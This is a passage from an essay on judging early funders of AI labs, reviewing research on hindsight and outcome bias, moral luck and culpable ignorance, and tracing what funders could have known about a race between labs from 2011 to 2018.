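Knowing about the race can distort how we judge its early funders in two ways. Hindsight bias makes what happened seem to have been more likely. Outcome bias changes how people rate the decision, even when they agree on how likely the outcome was. Suppose a surgeon performs an operation that kills 5% of patients, and this patient dies. Someone who concludes that the risk must have been higher shows hindsight bias. Someone who accepts the 5% but thinks the surgeon decided badly because the patient died shows outcome bias.

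Believers in resultant moral luck may think some of the second reaction is justified, but they still need an accurate probability. Otsuka and Rosebury, for different reasons, both need to know how large a risk the surgeon accepted. Hindsight bias distorts that estimate, so it is a problem whoever is right about moral luck.

### How a known result changes the odds

According to Bernstein et al.'s *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff was the first to study hindsight bias experimentally. As a graduate student, he had read an article by Paul Meehl about clinicians' exaggerated feeling that they had known all along how their cases would turn out. He suspected that people feel the same way about political events.

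In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff tested the idea on about 370 students in Israel. The students read short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One passage covered the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had only some 12,000 men but knew how to fight in the mountains. The students assigned probabilities to four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group was not told the outcome. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence presenting a different ending as the true one, so three of them read something false.

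Students who did not know how the war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, on average, and the Gurkhas 21.3%. Students told that the British had won gave them 57.2%, and students told that the Gurkhas had won gave them 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases, and in all of them students rated an ending as more likely when told it had happened. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Reporting an ending roughly doubled its odds, and the proportional increase was largest for unlikely endings. Most of the reported endings were false, so the students cannot have been recalling real history.

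The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage about Nepal mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Someone who reads a lab's founding documents in 2026 probably has the same trouble. Any line about products or computing power now looks like the start of the race, though a reader in 2021 might have passed over it.

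Fischhoff then gave other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without it. They overestimated what they would have known, and in a third experiment students also overestimated what other people had known. Honestly trying to ignore the outcome is therefore weak protection against hindsight bias, because people do not notice how much it has changed their view. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the 1975 paper, treats this as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they have had to learn.

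Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. A public atlas of replications lists three for the original publication, Fischhoff (1975), *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 on Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same paper repeated an experiment on judgments about the future from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, and found a smaller effect of 0.40 with 608 people.

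The other two attempts, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025, failed, and Seda and colleagues wrote of the original's "low replicability". Both also tested whether symptoms of depression change the effect. The atlas gives no sample sizes for them, so it is hard to tell how much they should count against a success with 890 people. The newer experiments on blame are a better reason to trust the basic finding, because they use quite different stories and keep finding the same shift in probability. The size of the shift seems to depend on the material, so the 10.8 points can't be assumed to apply to AI labs.

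### When a wrong probability reverses the verdict

Kneer and Skoczeń point out in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* that legal negligence depends on the risk a reasonable person would have seen at the time, not on how the risk looks afterwards. Under a well-known test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

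Skipping a precaution that costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 is reasonable if the probability of the loss is 5%, because the expected loss is only 5. A judge who misremembers the probability as 20% calculates an expected loss of 20 and finds the person who skipped the precaution negligent, despite applying the test correctly.

A jump from 5% to 20% multiplies the odds by 4.75, while the largest multiple in Fischhoff's data was 3.5. If hindsight doubles the judge's odds, which is a more ordinary effect, 5% becomes 9.5%, still just under the 10% at which the verdict changes. A true probability between about 5.3% and 10% would rise above that threshold. Hindsight bias of ordinary size therefore changes the verdict only in close cases. It would not affect the verdict on a 1% risk, which would stay below 10%, or a 30% risk, which was already above it.

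Good results distort judgment in the other direction. If the probability of harm was 20% and nothing went wrong, a judge may remember it as 5% and call a careless person prudent. Admirers who credit a funder with foreseeing that everything would be fine need correcting as much as critics do.

The test fits funders of AI labs poorly, because the loss they feared was enormous. Suppose the loss is 1,000,000 and the precaution still costs 10. The precaution is then worth taking if it cuts the probability of disaster by more than a thousandth of a percentage point, and it hardly matters whether the judge remembers the danger as 5% or 20%. The judgment depends instead on how much the precaution would have reduced the danger, and a small shareholder who demanded a promise from the founders may not have reduced it at all. People could also misjudge that reduction in hindsight, by assuming that an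 untried safeguard would have worked, but none of these experiments measured this.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the legal question in 1995. In a mock hearing, some participants considered whether a city should pay to protect riverside property against floods, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Others considered parallel evidence in a mock trial after a flood, and most of them found the city negligent for not paying for the protection. A procedure meant to reduce hindsight bias made no significant difference in a third group, which also knew about the flood. Kneer and Skoczeń note that participants in the 1995 study judged the city's culpability partly by how probable they thought the flood was.

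### One story, or two side by side

Those mock jurors saw one ending each, as most people do in real life. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery asked what happens when people see both endings. Their first story is close to Nagel's example of the baby in the bath. A mother is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand near the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one version, Anna comes back to find her son drowned. In the other, Beth finds her son where she left him, and he enjoys his bath.

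Among 196 people who each read one version, those who read about Anna blamed her more than the others blamed Beth (effect size 0.39) and wanted to punish her much more (0.79). In a separate group of 95 people who read both versions, 87% blamed the two mothers equally, and 89% thought they had acted equally wrongly. A third group was asked whether Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, and 87% agreed.

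People treated punishment differently. Only 64% of those who read both stories gave the mothers the same punishment, and 52% of the third group agreed that the mothers deserved the same. Kneer and Machery do not find this very puzzling, because punishment has other purposes, such as deterrence. Rosebury made much the same point about the penal code. The outcome therefore has more bearing on a debate about what funders should pay or lose than on one about what they did wrong.

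A further experiment with 566 people, who again read one version each, helps to explain the extra blame. Readers gave Anna and Beth about the same ratings for knowing or believing that an accident would happen. But they put the probability of an accident at 59% if the boy had died and at 47% if he had not, and they agreed more strongly that Anna *should* have believed the danger to be high. Kneer and Machery used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the outcome's effect passes through each of these judgments. Readers who learned that the boy had died gave a higher probability, the higher probability made the mother seem more negligent, and the negligence accounted for part of the harsher judgment. People who reasoned this way were following the negligence test, but with a probability inflated by knowing the outcome.

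The pattern held for a second story, about a toymaker who uses imported paint without testing it for lead. People's judgments of probability and negligence accounted for all of the outcome's detectable effect on blame, but not for its effect on punishment. Of 320 people who read about both a lucky toymaker and an unlucky one, 83% blamed them equally and 55% gave them the same punishment.

The participants were Americans recruited online, and Kneer and Machery ask for tests in other cultures. The characters in the stories could also easily have avoided the danger, by taking the boy along to the phone or sending the paint to a laboratory. A funder's precautions were less obvious, so the experiments are better evidence about how people react to results than about how careful any funder was. Still, critics of the early funders are like the participants who read only one story. They know Anthropic's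 history in detail, but few could name a safety-minded lab that raised money in the same years and failed.

### Which remedies worked

Kneer and Skoczeń looked for ways to correct for hindsight. They ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants in all, and preregistered them by publishing their plans before collecting the data. Most of their paper concerns Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. In earlier years she paid for precautions against flooding, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. Either the river stays low, or an unexpected storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. A second set of experiments concerns a man who tests a repaired car by speeding through a usually deserted intersection, and who either meets no one or injures another driver.

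The experiments tested three remedies. The first was to have people estimate the probability before they learned the outcome, in the hope that they would stick to their estimate. The second was to show people both outcomes and then tell them which had happened. The third was to tell them that an expert witness in court had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table gives the gap, in Cohen's d, between people who learned of the harm and people who learned that all went well.

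| Remedy | Blame, flood | Blame, car | Punishment, flood | Punishment, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Estimate the probability before learning the result | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| See both endings | 0.48 | No detectable gap | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Hear an expert's probability | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.12 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.70 means that the average person who read about the deaths blamed Ms Russel more than 76% of the others did. With a gap of 0.38 the figure is about 65%, and with no gap it would be 50%.

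Estimating first did not significantly reduce the effect of the result on judgments of negligence or blame when Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the two stories. Seeing both endings worked better. In the flood story, it removed any detectable gap in probability and negligence and roughly halved the gap in blame, which was 0.94 in a fresh group without the remedy. The expert's figure reduced the gap in the objective probability of a flood from 0.66 to 0.10 and removed the detectable gap in negligence.

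More than half of the participants still put the probability above 5% after reading the expert's estimate of 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń think that a more prominent figure would have worked better, which is plausible but untested. They also mention that an earlier attempt to reduce hindsight bias by explaining it to people failed, so a reader who has just learned about the bias should not expect to be immune to it.

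The blame that remains after the expert has spoken is mostly outcome bias. The two groups now gave similar probabilities and saw about the same negligence, but the group that read about the deaths still blamed Ms Russel somewhat more. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported this pattern in 1988, in five studies where undergraduates rated other people's medical decisions and money gambles. The students understood that they had all the information the decision maker had. They still rated the thinking as better when things turned out well, although the students Baron and Hershey asked said that results should not count.

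For blame, outcome bias seems to be the smaller of the two problems. A review published in 2000 found that, across earlier studies, the average correlation between the severity of an outcome and the blame people assigned for it was only 0.17. Outcome bias in punishment is harder to dismiss, because the gap in punishment remained after every remedy in both stories, and many people who compare the two cases endorse it.

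### Whether people are learning from the result

Some of what looks like bias may be sensible learning. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, argue this with the story of Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs while his family is away, and shoots at a moving shadow. In a 1989 experiment, people rated his blame at 3.61 out of 10 when he had killed a burglar and 5.78 when he had killed a family friend.

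Nobes and colleagues suggest that readers in the burglar group never thought of any other cause for the noises. Those who learned that the victim was a friend realised that Garmess could have called out a warning first. Nobes and colleagues call this "reasoned re-evaluation with the benefit of hindsight". It also explains why showing people both endings works, because everyone then considers that the noises might come from a friend. The success of Kneer and Skoczeń's remedies therefore can't settle which explanation is right.

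Fischhoff considered early on that people who raise their estimates after an event may be learning from it correctly. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the estimated chance that the fifth will be blue is 50%. Once the fifth comes up blue, the right estimate rises above 50%, to about 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start. Fischhoff and Beyth doubted that such learning explains most real cases, and suspected that people were mainly making the past look less surprising.

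But even a judge who learns perfectly from the outcome can reach an unfair verdict. Suppose Ms Russel's best evidence leaves it equally likely that the river floods in 4% of years or in 14% of years, so she should treat the risk as 9%. After a flood, the judge will give more weight to the higher figure and put the yearly risk at about 11.8%. If a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100, she was right to skip it at 9%, but she looks negligent at 11.8%. The judge has learned something true about the river and then held her to an estimate she could not have made. Kneer and Machery likewise say that it may be rational to assign different probabilities after different results, even if it is not rational to call one person more negligent than another.

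Nobes and colleagues are right, though, that a bad result can draw attention to a danger that people could have noticed beforehand. Someone looking at the race in 2026 may ask whether an investor in 2021 considered how a third lab would affect the other two, as long as they answer from evidence that existed in 2021.

An experiment with 241 people bears on whether a bad result can create a fault. In its scenarios, a man called Garmess was unarmed or carried a bat or a gun, and he either disturbed a burglar, who came to no harm, or killed a friend. When he was armed, people blamed him more if the friend died. When he was unarmed, they saw almost no negligence in what he did, and the death made no detectable difference to how much they blamed him. This fits the view that a result can make an existing fault worse but can't turn careful conduct into a fault. The question isn't quite settled, because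 a 2004 study in which Garmess merely called out found slightly more blame when the victim was innocent.

The same experiment helps address a doubt about Kneer and Machery's reasoning, which is that people might decide to blame someone first and then call the person negligent to justify it. Nobes and colleagues varied the weapon and found that negligence changed how much people blamed the person, even among those who read the same ending. They accept that blame may also have some influence on judgments of negligence.

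When a story leaves out how careful someone was, people make assumptions about it, and this may matter even more for the funders. In *They Should Have Known Better*, Nobes and Martin gave 343 people a story about Cynthia, who drives through a pile of leaves at her brother's request. The pile contains either only sticks or two hiding children, who die. Some versions described her as careful, others as negligent or reckless, and others didn't say. People who weren't told how careful she was blamed her about as much as people told she was negligent, and clearly more than people told she was careful. A critic who finds no record of an investor's doubts may likewise assume, without noticing, that the investor gave the matter no thought.

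A philosopher can accept all of Kneer and Machery's data and still find moral luck puzzling. They conclude that the puzzle hardly arises, since most people who compare a lucky and an unlucky person blame both equally. They liken the reaction to a single case to a first reading of "The horse raced past the barn fell", which sounds ungrammatical until the reader works out that it isn't. But people who compare two stories reveal the principle they hold on reflection. Nagel's puzzle, like Adam Smith's remark before it, is about how people judge the case in front of them, and the people who read only one story each did judge by the result.

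This reply defends the puzzle, but it doesn't support blaming a funder for the result. If people judge a single case more harshly because they overestimate how likely the outcome was, the fact that they keep doing it is no evidence that the harsher judgment is deserved. A minority (13% and 17% in the two groups) saw a difference in blame even with both stories in view, and their disagreement with Rosebury is real.

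### Judging a funder with less hindsight

The results suggest that anyone judging a funder, whether a journalist, a historian or a friend, should start with a file of what the funder could have read at the time. The person compiling it already knows the result, and in Fischhoff's experiments that knowledge changed which facts students thought relevant. It is therefore safer to choose documents by a rule, such as including everything the lab sent to investors and everything published on competition between labs in the two years before the decision, than to pick out what now seems telling.

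The judge then writes down probabilities from sources that predate the result. For an investor in a small AI lab, these might include the chance that the lab would become a leading competitor and the chance that its rivals would copy its safety policies. In the flood story the expert's 5% was true. No such figure exists for the AI race, and people at the time disagreed, so a range is more honest. If the investor looks careful at both ends of the range, the verdict is fairly safe. If the verdict changes within the range, the judge should call it uncertain. Because so many participants overlooked the expert's figure, it also makes sense to keep the range in view while writing the verdict.

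Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts need to be careful about who supplies an expert's figure, because it influences people so strongly. In American and British courts, each side presents its own experts. The same could easily happen here, with an admirer of the funders quoting the calmest forecasts of 2021 and a critic quoting the most alarming. This is another reason to decide how to choose sources before reading them.

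Someone who does not know the result can rate the decision from the file, which removes hindsight altogether. Fischhoff used the estimates of students who had not been told the ending as his standard. Suitable raters are hard to find for famous labs. If the file describes a safety-minded company whose founders had left a larger lab over how cautious it was, most people who follow technology will recognise Anthropic, even without the names. A judge could disguise the case as one about biotechnology, but that may hide the details that matter. Blind rating is easier with obscure labs and small grants, and easier still if a foundation has outsiders review its decisions when it makes them and keeps the reviews.

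Finally, the judge writes the verdict twice, once for what happened and once for the opposite outcome, such as the lab staying a small research group or its rivals slowing down to match its caution. If the two verdicts differ, the judge should be able to explain the difference by naming something the funder knew or failed to ask. Otherwise, the difference comes from the result alone. A judge who follows Nagel may keep it but should label it as a judgment about luck, and one who follows Rosebury should remove it.

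Nobes and colleagues sensibly suggest deciding how negligent and how blameworthy someone was before deciding on any punishment. For a funder, this means writing the verdict on the decision before considering what they owe.

| Step | Closest test | What happened | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the verdict for the opposite result too | Kneer and Skoczeń showed people both endings | The gap in blame halved in one story and vanished in the other | Whether it helps someone who has known the real ending for years |
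| Fix the probability from dated sources | Kneer and Skoczeń quoted an expert's 5% | The gaps in probability and negligence were no longer detectable, and some of the gap in blame remained | Ranges, and sources that disagree |
| Ask a rater who does not know the result | Fischhoff compared students with and without an ending | The known ending gained 10.8 points on average | Whether it makes verdicts on real, famous cases fairer |
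| Decide on blame before any penalty | None | Nobes and colleagues recommend it | The step itself |
| Estimate the probability before learning the result | Kneer and Skoczeń | Little or no effect on blame | Nothing useful here, since the judge already knows |
| Remember that hindsight bias exists | An earlier experiment that explained the bias to people | It failed | Longer training |

The participants who saw both endings spent a few minutes judging strangers in an invented story. A critic who has argued about OpenAI and Anthropic for years has more to unlearn and probably has a position to defend, so the benefit may well be smaller than the one in the table.

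There is little reason to think that professionals are immune to hindsight. Kneer and Skoczeń cite studies in France and Germany in which legal experts also let a bad result influence their view of what a person had intended or known, along with one study that points the other way. Those studies concern intention and knowledge, and Kneer and Skoczeń leave for future research whether professional training protects judgments of probability and negligence. Specialists in AI may know better than lay people how likely a race looked in 2021, but they have also followed it closely since, so their recollections need the same correction.

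## Establishing what a funder could have foreseen

"What a funder could have foreseen" can mean what the funder believed, what the evidence supported at the time, or what a reasonable person in that position would have found out. These often differ, because a donor may believe something the evidence does not support or may not have read a paper that contains good evidence.

An email exchange from OpenAI's first weeks shows one risk that an early funder was warned about. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, who was telling interviewers that OpenAI would share its work with everyone. Hassabis warned that this approach "may increase the risk to the world", linked to an essay that argued the point, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that the essay was about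 a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability, and that OpenAI could share less as it came closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

Musk knew of the objection and accepted an answer to it. The evidence in 2016 could not settle whether a hard takeoff would happen, so reasonable donors could disagree. His inquiry looks weakest in its sources, since the objection came from a rival who stood to gain if OpenAI failed and the answer came from one of OpenAI's founders. A careful donor would also have asked someone with no stake in either lab, and Musk may have done so in conversations that were not recorded.

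Judgments of a funder should rest mainly on what a reasonable inquiry would have found at the time, because judging only by what the funder believed would excuse one who deliberately avoided asking. The funder's actual beliefs still matter if they saw more than others did, since a funder who knew of a danger can't be excused on the grounds that most people would have missed it. But no funder could have foreseen a danger that nobody yet had reason to suspect, however carefully they inquired.

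### When ignorance is a fault

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, one about the person's control over the action and one about what the person knew, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* adds that writers tend to treat foresight of a consequence as a true belief that it will happen. This definition doesn't suit funders well, because a funder who gives a dangerous race a 20% chance does not believe it will happen, but can hardly claim ignorance if it does. It makes more sense to ask what probability funders gave the race, or should have given it.

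Holly Smith set out the modern problem in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He did not know the danger, but he would have known it if he had read his latest medical journal. Smith separates the failure to read, which she calls the benighting act, from the harmful treatment that follows, and asks whether the treatment makes him any more blameworthy than the failure alone. The question resembles the one about the two drivers, because two doctors may both neglect the journal and only one may ever treat a baby who needs oxygen.

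Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that ignorance excuses far more often than people think. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, begins by distinguishing doing wrong from deserving blame for it. A kleptomaniac who takes a chocolate bar acts wrongly, but may not be blameworthy. Rosen then argues that people who do wrong in ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant, which requires that they were to blame for an earlier failure to inform themselves. If they did not realise at that point that they ought to find out more, the same question arises about that ignorance. Tracing blame back this way ends only at a moment when the person knew what they ought to do and did otherwise, which philosophers call clear-eyed akrasia.

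Clear-eyed akrasia, in which someone knowingly acts against their own judgment, is hard to identify from outside. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, reports that Rosen concluded in 2004 that we never know that anyone is blameworthy, because we never know that clear-eyed akrasia has occurred. Zimmerman has defended his own version since 1997 and devoted a book to it in 2022, which Robichaud (2025) reviews in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*. Blaming a funder under this standard would require something like an email in which an investor admits that he ought to ask about competition between labs and decides not to. Almost nobody writes such an email, so the standard would acquit nearly everyone.

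Wieland's *Ethics of ignorance* (2020) calls views like Rosen's and Zimmerman's volitionism and contrasts them with attributionism, which holds people culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. FitzPatrick's *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* rejects volitionism and argues that people can be culpable if they failed to inform themselves because of vices they exercised voluntarily, even if they never knowingly did wrong. Rudy's *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* objects that volitionism relies on too narrow an idea of control, and bases its own account on a person's capacities.

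A venture investor might buy shares in an AI lab without ever wondering how its rivals will react. Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse him unless he had earlier failed to look into something he knew he should. An attributionist would ask whether he failed to wonder because he didn't care who got hurt. FitzPatrick would look for laziness or complacency, and Rudy would ask whether he was able to notice the problem. All of them would blame an investor who knew the danger, knew he should look into it and chose not to. The dispute therefore matters most for funders who came to AI with no interest in its risks. Tallinn, Musk and Holden Karnofsky had all discussed those risks before they funded AI labs.

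### What courts ask of company directors

Judges face a similar problem when shareholders sue directors over a decision that lost money. Under the business judgment rule, which Delaware courts have developed most fully, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders can rebut the presumption by proving, for example, that the directors were grossly negligent in gathering information or had a personal interest in the deal. If they don't, the court does not ask whether the decision was wise.

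Two Delaware cases show how little the result can matter. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court ruled against the directors of Trans Union even though they had sold the company for well above its market price. They had approved the sale in a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive and without a valuation study. Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors for failing to monitor the risks that had cost the bank billions in the mortgage crisis. In 2009 the court dismissed that claim and warned against judging risk in hindsight.

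The business judgment rule offers a suitable method for judging funders, but its standard of care is too low for them. Courts are lenient with directors partly because shareholders chose to take risks and can spread their money over many companies, whereas the public never agreed to bear the risk of an AI race. Gross negligence is also a much looser standard than ordinary negligence, under which the care required grows with the possible loss. People judging funders can still use the questions courts ask about directors: whom they consulted, what they read, how long they took, and whether they heard anyone argue the other side. A personal interest weakens a director's protection, and by analogy an investor who will profit from a lab's growth should face closer questions than a donor.

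### What people were saying in 2011

Answering those questions requires a dated record of what a funder could have found at the time. In April 2011, Shulman and Armstrong described how states might race to build advanced AI. The first country to build it might gain overwhelming military power, while the whole world would share the risk of an accident, so each government would be tempted to trade safety for speed. They expected the states most careless about risk to be the most likely to lead. In a comment, a reader asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration and suggested IBM.

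The following month Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, spoke by phone with Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that Tallinn supported. Dario Amodei joined the call. Within ten years, Karnofsky had joined OpenAI's board and Tallinn had led the first large investment in Amodei's company. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued their discussion by email until late June and then published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), so any later funder could have read it.

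Tallinn put the probability of people dying in a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in double digits". He gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, which Karnofsky found reasonable. They disagreed about what AGI would look like. Karnofsky pictured something like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to a person. Tallinn replied that anyone could add a simple program to carry out the recommendations. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the problem well enough to help. He suggested that there might be no bomb, or that "the actions we associate with defusing the bomb" might be the ones most likely to set it off.

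On 25 May Tallinn also asked Karnofsky whether groups with competing systems would face "enormous strategic pressure" to make theirs the most powerful, to cut the time it spent waiting for humans, and to sabotage their rivals. Karnofsky agreed, but thought it hardly relevant, because the first reckless person to switch on such a machine would probably win at once. Neither of them connected this pressure with funding a lab. Tallinn instead said that "the world needs many more safety-conscious research groups", commercial or not, and that he knew of only two to five.

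So two future funders had agreed in writing, years before they paid, that competition creates pressure to hand control to machines. But they were discussing a hypothetical machine, so it's unfair to treat their agreement as a forecast about OpenAI or Anthropic. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), a forum post, quotes Karnofsky's conclusion that the two men differed mainly over philosophy and how people would behave, and much less over computing. Beliefs also changed over time. In Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), Karnofsky said that he saw existential risks as "really low probabilities in general", though he expected the others to call AI a special case. Judging the grant he made in 2017 requires knowing his views from that year.

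### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry mathematically. *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

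If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than a rival's win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes disaster slightly more likely in the cases the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, no team gains by cutting safety, so every team chooses full safety.

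When μ (how much skill matters) and *e* (how much the teams dislike each other) both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 67% with three. The danger also depends on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas to this fierce race and to a calmer one with μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Fierce, two teams | Fierce, three teams | Calmer, two teams | Calmer, three teams |
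|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 75% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 12.0% | 17.2% |

A third team usually makes a race more dangerous, but it makes the calmer race safer when each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against two rivals than against one. The paper recommends building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

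A donor who read this in 2015 would have had good reason to hesitate before funding another lab, but not proof that the lab would do harm. The model assumes that every team has the same enmity toward its rivals and the same attitude to disaster, whereas funders of a safety-minded lab were betting that their team was different. The model also assumes that the first powerful AI ends the race. Commercial labs release one product after another and can watch what their rivals do, which brings them closer to the bottom row.

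Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a race dynamic as a project's fear that another will overtake it, and noted that this fear can cause harm even if no rival exists. He favoured collaboration between projects. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that summer, so he at least had access to the argument before he helped to found OpenAI.

Surveys from those years gave less alarming timelines. Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that what followed would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Their median forecasts were a 50% chance that machines would outperform people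 at every task within 45 years and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and it did so about three years early. Neither survey covered which labs would lead or whether one more lab would speed the others up.

### OpenAI's critics, 2015 to 2018

After OpenAI launched in December 2015, Lawrence (2015) wrote in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* that AI experts welcomed the project, though he thought open algorithms were only a first step. Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published the essay that Hassabis later sent to Musk.

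Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) describes a race between Dr Good, who will test his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr Amoral would win a fair race because testing takes time, so the hope is that the best researchers will join Dr Good and give him a lead. But if Dr Good publishes his work, Dr Amoral can download it, skip the tests and switch the AI on. Alexander concedes that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and were easy to control, because it would stop one company from gaining too much power. But he thinks a hard takeoff is a serious enough possibility to outweigh this benefit.

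In the essay, Alexander criticizes OpenAI for giving its research away, which it later largely stopped doing, and his argument depends on a hard takeoff. People now cite the essay as a warning about the race, but when he discusses the race at the end, he describes it as a cause of OpenAI's founding, not a result. People in the field had told him that competition was already "heating up", and he saw OpenAI as "an act of desperation" by people who feared that careless teams would win it. He also hoped that the founders knew something he didn't.

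Others raised or disputed the same objection. *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015) compared OpenAI's plan to publishing instructions for a nuclear bomb, and its writer began to worry about killer AI only because of OpenAI. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) answered Alexander and argued that the public should oppose large secret projects. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good and the longer-term effects complex. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reported disagreement within the AI safety community as well as outside it. A donor who asked around in 2016 would have heard experts on both sides.

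In the spring of 2017, just after Open Philanthropy's grant, Hoffman (2017) argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI's existence could start a race. DeepMind had enjoyed a comfortable lead and could have taken the time to check its work. With a credible rival, each lab could hurry more as it saw the other hurry. Hoffman added that, among the people he knew who worried about AI risk, he had found nobody willing to defend the original idea of OpenAI as their own opinion.

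This is much closer to what the funders' critics say today, but Hoffman made it conditional. The race would matter if the two labs were working on something relevant to superintelligence. If they were not, which he thought more likely, he expected OpenAI to do harm by drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from safety research. Readers of his essay also disputed its premise. One pointed out that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu already had research groups when OpenAI began. Another, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that a race was coming but thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more to start one in Asia.

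A year later OpenAI said much the same thing about itself. In its charter of April 2018, it expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a draft of the charter. OpenAI also wrote that a lab has to be "on the cutting edge" to have any influence, since advocacy alone would not be enough. The danger of a race and the motive for joining one were therefore both in the same short public document. By 2021 an investor also had evidence that did not exist when Musk first gave money, because OpenAI, a non-profit, had found that it needed billions of dollars and had taken them from Microsoft.

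### Predictions that failed

Looking back for warnings makes the past seem clearer than it was. Suppose that in 2016 fifty people each made a confident prediction about a new lab, ten for each of five possible futures. One of those futures happens, so ten people are right. A critic who searches for accurate warnings finds those ten and concludes that everybody should have known. But a donor in 2016 would have had to choose among all fifty predictions, forty of which were wrong.

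To judge what a funder could have foreseen, we should collect confident predictions from the years of the funding, whether or not they came true, especially from people well placed to know. The OpenAI emails contain several. OpenAI (2024) recounts that Musk put the lab's chance of success at 0 when he left, and OpenAI says in a later timeline that he predicted it would certainly fail unless it merged with Tesla.

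| Date | Who | Prediction | What happened |
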